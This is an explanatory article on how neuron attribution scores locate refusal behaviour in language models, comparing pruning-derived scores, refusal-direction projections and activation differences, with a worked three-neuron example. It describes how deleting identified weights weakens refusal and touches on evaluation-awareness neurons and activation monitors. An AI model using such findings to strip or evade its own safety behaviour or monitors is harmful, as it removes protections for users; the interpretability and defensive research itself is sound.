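# Which neuron attribution scores for safety behaviour survive sanity checks

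## Neurons, refusal and attribution scores

A neuron attribution score estimates how much one neuron in a neural network contributed to a given output. Safety researchers compute these scores for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, to find the neurons that make a model refuse requests, such as a request for help with fraud. A model of typical size has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and several papers since 2024 have claimed that refusal depends on a few percent of them. Judging those claims requires some knowledge of how a language model computes and what safety training changes in it.

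### What a neuron does

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Current models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass along a vector of some thousands of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Much later work follows the account of the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back. The stream at any depth therefore equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and an addition persists unless a later layer cancels it.

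Each layer makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on one token's vector by itself. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalization, with $r$ for the stream:

$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attention}(r), \qquad r'' = r' + \mathrm{FFN}(r')$$

After the last layer, the model turns the stream into one number for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's number, the more likely it is to come next.

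The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. In the original transformer this block had two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate, and several of them predicted text better. (Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence".) One version, SwiGLU, went on to become the choice of the PaLM, Llama and Qwen model families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. For an input vector $x$ it computes

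$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Each entry of the vector inside the outer brackets is a hidden unit, and "neuron" without further qualification means a hidden unit. Neuron $j$ has a row $g_j$ in the gate matrix, a row $u_j$ in the up matrix and a column $d_j$ in the down matrix. Its activation is $a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)$, and the output of the block is a plain sum over neurons:

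$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

The column $d_j$ is the neuron's write vector. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) base their analysis of refusal on this sum. They give the activation in its older, ungated form, but the sum also holds with the gate used in the Llama and Qwen models they study.

Suppose the gate row yields 2 and the up row 0.5. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 0.88, and the neuron adds 0.88 times its write vector to the stream. If the up row yields −0.5, the neuron adds the same vector reversed. A neuron can push the stream either way along one fixed line, and the product of its activation and write vector is exactly that push, which is why scores that multiply activations by weights are appealing. However, the product leaves out the effect of later layers, which take the altered stream as input and may amplify or cancel the push.

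There is some reason to study single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that the non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which distinguishes these units from arbitrary directions in the same space. It also reports that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and cars. A neuron that matters for refusal may therefore well have other functions.

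### Three meanings of "neuron"

Papers on refusal use "neuron" for three different objects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, mean a hidden unit, as do Chu and colleagues. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, mean a single weight in a matrix. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, mean a weight row, the weights that produce one output number of a linear layer. They rank rows from the attention and feed-forward blocks together.

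Percentages from these papers are therefore hard to compare. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the weights in Llama 2's chat models are safety-critical, which is about 200 million weights in the 7-billion-weight version. Chen and colleagues select 20,000 of the roughly 350,000 hidden units in the Llama 2 model of the same size, or about 5.7 percent.

Only some weight rows correspond to single neurons. Setting row $j$ of the gate matrix to zero makes the gate Swish(0), which is 0, so neuron $j$ outputs zero. Zeroing row $j$ of the up matrix has the same effect. *SafeNexus* (2026) accordingly defines a neuron as a row of either matrix. A row of the down matrix, however, holds one weight from every neuron in the block, so zeroing it sets one coordinate of the block's output to zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, together with the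 matrices that read and write it, without changing the model's behaviour, so a single coordinate of the stream has no special status.

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) compare methods that locate safety in single weights, rows or columns, whole layers, or the small matrices that a fine-tuning technique called LoRA adds to a model. They find no consensus on which is right.

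### How a model comes to refuse

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to continue text. Further training turns it into an assistant, usually in two stages, which Chen and colleagues describe. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example requests and replies. The second is preference learning, in which people compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Preference learning can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on a separate reward model, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons. The result is an instruction-tuned model.

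Post-training has a large effect on refusal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I can't". The base model refused 21 percent of the time, a version with SFT alone 99 percent, and the full instruction-tuned model 98 percent. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) instead measured unsafe answers to harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate fell from 39.0 percent in the base model to 3.0 percent after SFT, and ended at 3.9 percent after DPO and reinforcement learning. The refusal and unsafe-answer rates need not add up to 100 percent, because a base model's off-topic reply neither refuses nor helps.

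A base model is not a clean example of a model without refusal either. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and chat models refused 90 percent, while both refused 3 percent of harmless ones. Some developers now deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of dialogues, made from harmful web pages, in which an assistant refuses and explains why.

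Instruction-tuned models vary widely in how they respond to harmful requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 percent of a benchmark's harmful requests. OpenAI moved away from flat refusals with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits help, including indirect help, so the model often gives a safe partial answer. Attribution scores that depend on a sharp contrast between refusing and complying probably work less well on such a model.

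### The refusal direction

Refusal leaves a trace in the residual stream that researchers can compute with simple averages. They run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the stream at a chosen layer and token, average each set, and subtract:

$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

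The result is the refusal direction, here scaled to length one. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts of each kind and the last token of each prompt. Du and colleagues use 128 of each, compute a candidate direction at every layer and token position, and keep the most effective one. Chu and colleagues average over the tokens of the model's reply and use pairs of prompts that differ by a single word. The pairing matters because a difference of averages reflects any difference between the two sets, and unrelated sets of prompts differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm.

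Researchers can project the stream onto the refusal direction to get a reading of how strongly the model leans towards refusing, or project a neuron's push onto it to get one kind of attribution score. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the readings were +2.5 to +3.1 for requests the model answered and +6.3 to +8.3 for requests it refused, in units of the standard deviation over 10,000 benign requests.

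Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction has little similarity to the tuned model's and transfers poorly to the tuned model. Kissane and colleagues concluded from two model pairs that chat training reinforces a mechanism already present in the base model. These findings are partly compatible, because Kissane and colleagues transferred the chat model's direction to the base model, and Du and colleagues agree that this works. Refusal may also involve more than one direction, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four that produce different styles of refusal.

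### Attribution, ablation and patching

Attribution assigns shares of an output to the parts that produced it. Older work, mostly on images, divided a prediction among the parts of the input, while work on refusal divides a behaviour among a network's internal parts. Both calculations describe the network as it ran, so researchers have to intervene to learn what would have happened without a given part.

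Ablation means removing a component to see what changes. One way is to set a neuron's activation to zero, but later layers may seldom receive that value, so the change can come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the neuron's signal. For this reason, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, replaces the activation with its average, then measures the drop in the probability of refusal. It also runs the procedure on 300 control neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates, because some layers may be sensitive to any disturbance.

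Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the corresponding value from another run. Du and colleagues used it to find where a model stores facts. They recorded the model's internal vectors on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and on a false one with Seattle in place of Paris. They then ran the false statement again with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the true run. If the model's verdict flips from false to true, the layer and token of that vector carry the fact.

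This scheme is awkward for refusal, because a refusal spans many tokens and safety training changes the model rather than the prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore patch between two models. For each token, they run the safety-trained model on the text so far, copy the chosen neurons' activations into the model without safety training, and use that model to generate the token. The method requires neuron $j$ to mean the same thing in both models. Chen and colleagues ensured this by using a form of training that only rescales activations and leaves the write vectors unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the write vectors.

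### Why locate refusal

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer could freeze them to protect it, which Li and colleagues call a central reason to search for those weights. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified and found that this protected refusal only against small changes to the model.

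Another is repair. *NeST* (2026) restores safety to a fine-tuned model by adjusting only its safety neurons, which it identifies by finding the safety neurons in the original model and taking those at the same positions. Without any training, Chu and colleagues enlarge the write vectors of safety neurons and the outputs of certain attention components. Across six models, this raised the rate of safe responses to adversarial prompts from 43.2 to 69.7 percent and lowered average accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.7 percent.

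Chen and colleagues also built a monitor, a simple classifier that uses the activations of safety neurons to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its reply will be harmful. Some of the work aims only at understanding. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) distinguishes the point where a request's harmfulness can be detected in the model's internal state from the point where a block writes evidence of refusal into the stream. Wei and colleagues wanted to know why safety training is so fragile, and suspected that it depends on too few weights.

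For monitoring, a score only needs to identify neurons whose activity correlates with refusal. For choosing which neurons to freeze or strengthen, it must identify neurons that help cause refusal, including on requests that were not used to compute the score.

### Three questions about a score

Eswar and colleagues observe that pruning, circuit analysis and safety editing all assume that an attribution score predicts what an intervention does. They define a score as faithful if intervening on the top-ranked components produces the intended effect and intervening on the same number of random components in each layer does not. They don't require the top-ranked components to be necessary for the effect. Several separate sets of components might each be enough to produce refusal, and a score that finds one of them would pass, even though that set could not be called *the* mechanism.

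One sanity check is whether a score picks the same neurons on different prompts. Every score that uses activations depends on its calibration prompts, the ones on which researchers compute it. Li and colleagues argue that a real safety region should be a property of the model, so prompts about fraud and prompts about violence should identify the same region. They measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of components in every selected set divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1.

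One test of an attribution score for refusal is whether it would look the same if refusal were absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, whose internal values correlated with whether a film review was positive. A standard statistical correction removes that result, but in harder cases an effect is well above chance and still no larger than in a random network. The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on the same architecture with randomized weights.

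For refusal, "absent" could mean a model with random weights or a base model, but base models already refuse sometimes, which complicates the second comparison. Some comparison of this kind is still needed, because a score can be stable across prompts without measuring anything about refusal. For example, a score that ranked neurons only by the length of their write vectors would return the same list for every set of prompts, and it would produce an equally clear ranking for a model that had never refused anything.

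## How the scores are computed

Several of the scores behind claims about safety neurons were first used for pruning, which means deleting weights from a network to make it smaller or faster. A pruning score estimates how much damage deleting each weight would do, so that the weights with low scores can be removed. Wei and colleagues instead looked for weights with high scores on examples of refusal, reasoning that refusal should depend on them. Other scores start from a neuron's activation or its write vector. Despite their different formulas, most of the scores estimate the effect of deleting something. They differ in whether they measure that effect at the output of one matrix, in the residual stream, along the refusal direction, or in the model's final loss.

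### Wanda: change in one matrix's output

The simplest pruning rule deletes the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain how this rule fails with a unit that has only two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. To put numbers on their example, let the weights be 0.1 and 1 and the inputs 100 and 1. The small weight contributes 10 to the output and the large weight contributes 1, so deleting the small one changes the output ten times as much. Inputs can differ this much in large language models, where a few internal features reach about 100 times the typical size.

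Their remedy, Wanda, multiplies each weight by the size of the input it receives. Let $X_j$ be the list of values that input $j$ takes over all the calibration tokens. The score of the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

For a single deletion this is exact. Without the weight $W_{ij}$, output $i$ changes by $W_{ij}x_j$ on each token, and the length of that change over all tokens is $S_{ij}$. The approximation comes in when several weights go at once. If $W_{ij}$ and $W_{ik}$ both go, the squared change in output $i$ is

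$$S_{ij}^2 + S_{ik}^2 + 2\,W_{ij}W_{ik}\,(X_j\cdot X_k)$$

and Wanda leaves out the last term, which can be large when inputs $j$ and $k$ rise and fall together. Sun and colleagues reach the same point from the other end. They start from the more elaborate metric of an earlier method, SparseGPT, drop its damping constant and every term that relates two different inputs, and arrive at the square of Wanda.

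Wanda was designed to preserve the output of one matrix when weights are deleted, regardless of what later layers do with that output, and it does this well. When Sun and colleagues used it to delete half the weights of the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.0 to 66.7 percent, compared with 62.7 percent when they deleted the smallest weights instead. The 7-billion-weight model lost more accuracy, falling from 60.0 to 54.2 percent with Wanda and to 46.9 percent with the simpler rule. Refusal affects Wanda's calculation only through the choice of calibration text.

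Wei and colleagues gave Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model 420 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark and collected its refusals. They then computed $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ over the tokens of the replies, excluding the prompts, because they wanted the weights that contribute to the response. One version of the data contains the whole reply, and another contains only the opening refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry".

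They also kept Wanda's method of ranking weights within each row of a matrix rather than across the whole matrix or model. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better for language models, though not for image classifiers. However, a list of the top 5 percent then takes 5 percent of every row in every layer, so the list cannot show by itself that refusal depends on some layers more than on others.

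### SNIP: estimated change in the loss

Refusal depends on the model's reply, and damage to the reply may have little to do with the change in one matrix's output. A standard measure of this damage is the loss, which for a prompt and a given reply is $L = -\log p(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt})$. If the reply is a refusal, a higher loss means the model has become less likely to write it.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to prune networks before training them, and defined the importance of a weight by the change in loss when it disappears. They attach a switch $c_j$ to every weight, so that the network uses $c_jw_j$ in place of $w_j$, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The quantity they want is the loss with all switches on minus the loss with switch $j$ off. Computing it directly takes one run over the data for every weight, which is hopeless for billions of weights. They therefore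 let the switch take values between 0 and 1 and ask how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to close. By the chain rule, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out,

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

A single forward and backward pass through the network gives the product of each weight and the gradient of the loss with respect to it. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.4, the product is −0.2, so setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.2.

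Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example $x$ and then average over the examples:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

The absolute value is somewhat questionable here. Lee and colleagues dropped the sign because, in an untrained network, a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping. In a trained model that refuses, the sign separates weights that support refusal from weights that oppose it, and SNIP gives both the same score. Taking the absolute value before averaging also gives a high score to a weight that helps some refusals and hinders others. However, averaging first might have left little to rank, because Wei and colleagues used the model's own refusals, and the signed gradient of this loss averages to zero over replies that a model samples freely.

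SNIP's other weakness is that it estimates the effect of removing a weight from the effect of changing it slightly. The gradient describes the loss only near the weight's present value, so the estimate can be badly off where the loss curves. However, the gradient is computed through every later layer, so SNIP partly accounts for how those layers change a weight's contribution, which Wanda does not.

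Both scores remain in common use. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them as baselines, calibrated on AdvBench prompts.

### The set difference

A weight can score high on refusals without being specific to refusal, because a model needs many of the same weights to write "I am sorry" as to write any other English sentence. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

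Their correction is to compute the score a second time, on ordinary instructions and replies from which they had filtered anything related to safety. Let $S^s(q)$ be the weights in the top $q$ percent of their row on the refusals, and $S^u(p)$ the weights in the top $p$ percent of their row on the ordinary data (the $u$ stands for utility). The safety-critical weights are those in the one set and outside the other:

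$$S(p,q) = S^s(q)\setminus S^u(p)$$

For example, a row of four weights might have scores of 9, 7, 2 and 1 on refusals and 8, 1, 3 and 0 on ordinary text. With $p$ and $q$ at 50 percent, the refusal set holds weights 1 and 2 and the utility set holds weights 1 and 3, so removing the utility set from the refusal set leaves only weight 2. Weight 1 is dropped even though it has the highest score on refusals. The method only compares ranks against a cut-off, so it ignores how much more important weight 1 is for refusals than for ordinary text.

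We can learn little about safety from the size of the resulting set, which can't exceed $q$ percent of the weights. With both thresholds at 5 percent, the set would be empty if the two rankings were identical and would contain 4.75 percent of the weights if they were unrelated. Wei and colleagues tried values of $p$ and $q$ from 0.1 to 90 and judged each pair by how deleting the selected weights affected safety and accuracy. Their figure of about 3 percent therefore reflects a good trade-off within that search, and a different tolerance for lost accuracy would have given a different figure. They used the set difference only with SNIP, because it did slightly better than Wanda in early experiments. Li and colleagues later used the set difference with both SNIP and Wanda, adding some thresholds, to measure how much the selected weights overlap across datasets.

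### The size of a neuron's write

Wanda and SNIP score single weights, but the step from there to a neuron's whole write vector $d_j$, a column of the down matrix, is short. In the down matrix, the input to column $j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, so every weight in the column has the Wanda score $|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert a_j\rVert_2$, where $a_j$ now stands for the list of the neuron's activations over the calibration tokens. Squaring these scores, adding them down the column and taking the root gives

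$$\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}^2\,\lVert a_j\rVert_2^2} = \lVert a_j\rVert_2\,\lVert d_j\rVert_2$$

On a single token, this score is $|a_j|\,\lVert d_j\rVert_2$, the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. It is the simplest score that multiplies activation by weight.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used the size of each neuron's write to pick the ten dominant neurons in each layer. They then examined cases where a feed-forward block lifted a token to the top of the model's ranking and it stayed there until the last layer. The dot product of a neuron's write with the token's vector gave the neuron's direct effect on that token's logit. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the strongest supporter among the ten dominant neurons contributed 8.5 on average and the strongest opponent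 −4.9, compared with 0.2 and −0.2 for ten random neurons. Neurons with large writes therefore tend to have large effects on the prediction, but they include strong opponents of the winning token as well as strong supporters.

The score also has a theoretical justification, but only under a condition. *WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the score to decide which activations a model can skip to save computing time. It proves that keeping the activations with the largest products best preserves one matrix's output if the matrix's columns are at right angles to each other. The squared error is then the sum of the squared lengths of the dropped writes. Otherwise, writes can cancel. If two neurons add 5 and −5 along the same line, both have large writes, but dropping the pair changes nothing. In tests on random matrices that met the condition, dropping a quarter of the activations produced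 an error of 0.70 with this score and 1.68 with activation size alone. Real models don't meet the condition, so *WINA* transforms their weights to enforce it.

The same quantity appears under another name in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They define a neuron's importance for a query $x$ as the change in the model's internal representation $h$ when the neuron is off. Switching off neuron $j$ removes one term from the block's sum, so on a single token

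$$\lVert h_{\setminus j}(x) - h(x)\rVert_2 = \lVert a_j\,d_j\rVert_2 = |a_j|\,\lVert d_j\rVert_2$$

Zhao and colleagues derive this in their appendix as a way to score all the neurons in a block at once instead of switching them off one by one. Unlike SNIP, the method doesn't need a correct reply to compare with, which they count as an advantage. They call a neuron a safety neuron if its importance reaches a threshold $\epsilon$ for every query in a set of harmful queries.

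That definition uses no harmless queries, so a neuron that writes strongly on any text will also pass on every harmful query. Zhao and colleagues report that the number of safety neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 8,912 with 10 documents to 2,329 with 200, and was still 2,314 with 800. They conclude that 200 documents suffice. But requiring neurons to pass on every query tends to shrink the set as queries are added, leaving those that pass on nearly everything. We would expect the same pattern if the remaining neurons simply write strongly on any text. In a later step, to protect safety during fine-tuning, they run the same detection on Wikipedia text and exclude the neurons that appear in both lists.

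Zhao and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention blocks. They observe that switching off unit $k$ in the up matrix has the same effect as switching it off in the down matrix, so one hidden unit can be counted twice. For the attention matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to, they measure the change in the attention pattern instead of the change in the representation. The definition applies one threshold to these two different quantities, so their finding that 77 percent of the safety neurons in Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model lie in attention blocks may depend partly on how the two scales compare.

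### Projection onto the refusal direction

The length of a write gives no indication of where the write points. If the refusal direction captures how refusal appears in the residual stream, the relevant part of a neuron's write is the part along that direction, and a dot product extracts it. Chu and colleagues define their safety alignment coefficient in this way. Writing $\rho_\ell$ for the refusal direction at layer $\ell$ and $y$ for a reply to a harmful prompt, the coefficient of neuron $j$ in that layer is

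$$c_j = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y} a_{j,t}\right](d_j\cdot\rho_\ell)$$

The bracket is the neuron's average activation over the reply tokens. The factor after it is a constant that depends on the neuron's weights and the direction. Chu and colleagues call neurons with large positive coefficients safety neurons. A neuron that pushes against refusal gets a negative coefficient, so this score, unlike SNIP and write size, distinguishes it from a neuron that pushes toward refusal.

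The result depends on how one defines the direction. The usual method, as in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compares two sets of prompts. Chu and colleagues compare replies, so their direction separates a refusal in progress from a helpful answer in progress. This is closer to the behaviour in question, but it probably also picks up the wording of refusals, since one set of replies is full of apologies and the other of instructions. They also don't scale the direction to unit length, which favours layers where the two kinds of reply lie far apart if someone ranks neurons from all layers in a single list.

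Chu and colleagues average the activation over harmful prompts only. They compare these with harmless prompts only through $\rho_\ell$, so a neuron that pushes towards refusal by the same amount on every prompt still gets a high coefficient. Subtracting the same average for the harmless replies would remove that high coefficient.

A score can also leave out the activation altogether. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) does this for neurons linked to a reasoning model's remarks that someone may be testing it. The paper computes the cosine between each neuron's write vector and the refusal direction of its layer, and counts a neuron as strongly aligned if the cosine's absolute value is in the top 0.1 percent of the layer's 27,648 neurons. Strongly aligned neurons were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among the test-awareness neurons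 as in random sets with the same number per layer, and none of 1,000 random draws had as many. The cosine describes what a neuron would write if it were active, but not whether it is active. Like the coefficient of Chu and colleagues, it covers only the neuron's direct contribution to the stream.

Gradients offer a way to include effects through later layers. Let $F$ be any output of the model, such as the log-probability of a refusal, and $\nabla_r F$ its gradient with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's block. By the chain rule,

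$$a_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = a_j\,(d_j\cdot\nabla_r F)$$

On a single token, this has the same form as the projection score, with the gradient in place of $\rho_\ell$. Using a projection score in effect assumes that later layers respond to the refusal direction as the gradient would indicate. Summing the signed version of SNIP down the neuron's column also gives the same product, so the projection and pruning scores are more closely related than their definitions suggest.

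*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of grammar, uses a modified gradient of this kind to list candidate neurons before intervening on them. It compares two versions of the score. The first is the product above, which estimates the neuron's contribution. The second replaces $a_j$ with the difference between the neuron's activations on two contrasting prompts, which estimates the effect of swapping one activation for the other. The two versions ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024. They may well agree less for refusal if the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and phrasing. Eswar and colleagues test two other methods on refusal. Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with a sum along a path, and layer-wise relevance propagation replaces it with fixed rules for sharing out the output.

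### Activation differences

Another approach scores neurons by how differently they activate on prompts that call for refusal, rather than by what they write. The simplest version subtracts a neuron's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) measures activations at the last token of the prompt and takes the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest absolute difference. *NeST* trains a simple classifier on the activations instead of subtracting averages.

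*SEAL* (2026) works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks and also pass every token through shared ones. For the shared blocks, it computes the difference $\Delta a_j$ from the values after the gate matrix, and selects neuron $j$ if

$$\frac{|\Delta a_j| - \mu}{\sigma} > 2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of $|\Delta a|$ over the neurons in the block. A rule of this type always finds something. If the differences were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution around zero, about 4.5 percent of the neurons would pass. That is close to the figure of roughly 3 percent that *SEAL* cites for the share of safety-critical neurons, so a small selected fraction is no evidence that the selected neurons concern safety.

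Differences between prompts mix harmfulness with topic and style. Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing two models on the same text. One has gone through SFT only, and the other has had further safety training with DPO. The SFT model writes replies to a set of prompts, both models then process the same prompts and replies, and each neuron receives a change score:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_{j,t}^{\mathrm{SFT}} - a_{j,t}^{\mathrm{DPO}}\right)^2}$$

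where $t$ runs over the $T$ tokens of the replies. Squaring removes the sign, so a neuron that safety training quietened counts as much as one that it made more active.

The safety training only rescales activations, which keeps each neuron's role the same in both models but biases the change score towards highly active neurons. For example, if training only multiplied every activation in a layer by 1.1, each neuron's change score would be a tenth of its typical activation, and the ranking would order neurons by how active they are.

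Chen and colleagues used the same method to identify the top neurons for helpfulness, and found that they overlap heavily with those for safety. They explain this by saying that the two abilities need different activation patterns in shared neurons. A bias towards highly active neurons could also produce the overlap, but it would not easily explain their finding that the top neurons for reasoning were distinct.

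### Three neurons

A small example shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the refusal direction is $(1,0)$. The refusal logit, which determines how likely the model is to refuse, equals the first coordinate. The stream contains only the outputs of three neurons, and no layers come after them.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
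| Activation on harmful prompts | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Activation on harmless prompts | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Write vector | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Write size on harmful prompts | 10 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Activation difference | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Projection onto the refusal direction | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Refusal logit after removing the neuron | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

With all three neurons, the refusal logit is 3.6 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones. Activation and write size both rank neuron 1 first, but removing it has no effect on refusal because it writes entirely along the other coordinate. Zhao and colleagues' removal score equals write size, so it also ranks neuron 1 first. The activation difference ranks neuron 3 first because its activation is 5 higher on harmful prompts, but its write vector is so short that removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Chen and colleagues' change score would also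 rank neuron 3 first if the model without safety training responded to harmful prompts as this model responds to harmless ones. Projection ranks neuron 2 first, and removing that neuron has the largest effect, lowering the logit by 3. Cosine alone gives neurons 2 and 3 the same score because both write vectors point exactly along the refusal direction.

Wanda selects one weight that matters for refusal and one that doesn't. The first row of the down matrix holds the weights 0, 1.5 and 0.1 for neurons 1, 2 and 3, with scores of 0, 3 and 0.6 on harmful prompts. The second row holds 1, 0 and 0, with scores of 10, 0 and 0. The top weights are therefore neuron 2's in the first row and neuron 1's in the second. Ranking by row always selects a weight from the second row, even though that row has no bearing on refusal. The set difference removes this weight by subtracting the top weights on harmless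 prompts, which belong to neuron 3 in the first row and neuron 1 in the second. Only neuron 2's weight remains.

SNIP also ranks neuron 2 first but underestimates its effect. If the probability of refusal is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the refusal logit, the model refuses with a probability of about 97 percent at $z = 3.6$. The loss is nearly flat there, so the gradient estimate of the increase in loss from deleting neuron 2's weight is only 0.08. The true increase is 0.41, about five times as much. For neuron 3, the estimate is 0.016 and the true increase is 0.022. The ranking is still correct here because both neurons act through the same logit, but in a real model the error can differ enough between components to change the ranking.

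Projection does so well in this example because the refusal logit is the projection of the stream onto the refusal direction. In an ordinary transformer, normalization and later layers can each make projection miss a neuron's effect on refusal. Normalization divides the stream by its overall size before the model reads it. The stream on harmful prompts is (3.6, 10), with a length of 10.6, so scaling it to length one shrinks the first coordinate to 0.34. Without neuron 1 the first coordinate would be 1, so neuron 1 now strongly suppresses refusal while its projection remains zero. A single neuron seldom dominates the length this much in a stream with thousands of coordinates. If a neuron in a later layer reads the second coordinate and writes along the first, neuron 1 affects refusal through that neuron, but its own projection is still zero.

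### What each score uses

The scores also differ in what a researcher needs to compute them. A contrast here is a comparison between harmful and harmless text, or between two models.

| Score | Activations | Weights | Gradients | Contrast | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (Sun and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| SNIP (Lee and colleagues) | Through the gradient | Yes | Yes | No | No |
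| SNIP with set difference (Wei and colleagues) | Through the gradient | Yes | Yes | Refusals against ordinary replies | No |
| Write size (Geva and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change when a neuron is off (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Projection onto the refusal direction (Chu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Only in the direction | No |
| Cosine with the refusal direction (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal*) | Only for the direction | Yes | No | Only in the direction | No |
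| Activation difference between prompts (*SEAL*) | Yes | No | No | Harmful against benign prompts | No |
| Change score between models (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Before and after safety training | Yes |

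## What axioms require of a score

Two attribution scores can rank the same neurons differently, and experiments do not always show which ranking is wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) encountered this problem with image classifiers in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A common test alters the pixels that a method ranks highest and checks whether the prediction drops, but it may also drop because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They could not think of an experiment that separated errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or the effects of an unnatural test image, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. They took several of these from economists' work on dividing the cost of a shared project. An axiom concerns a score's formula, so a proof can show whether the score satisfies it for every network.

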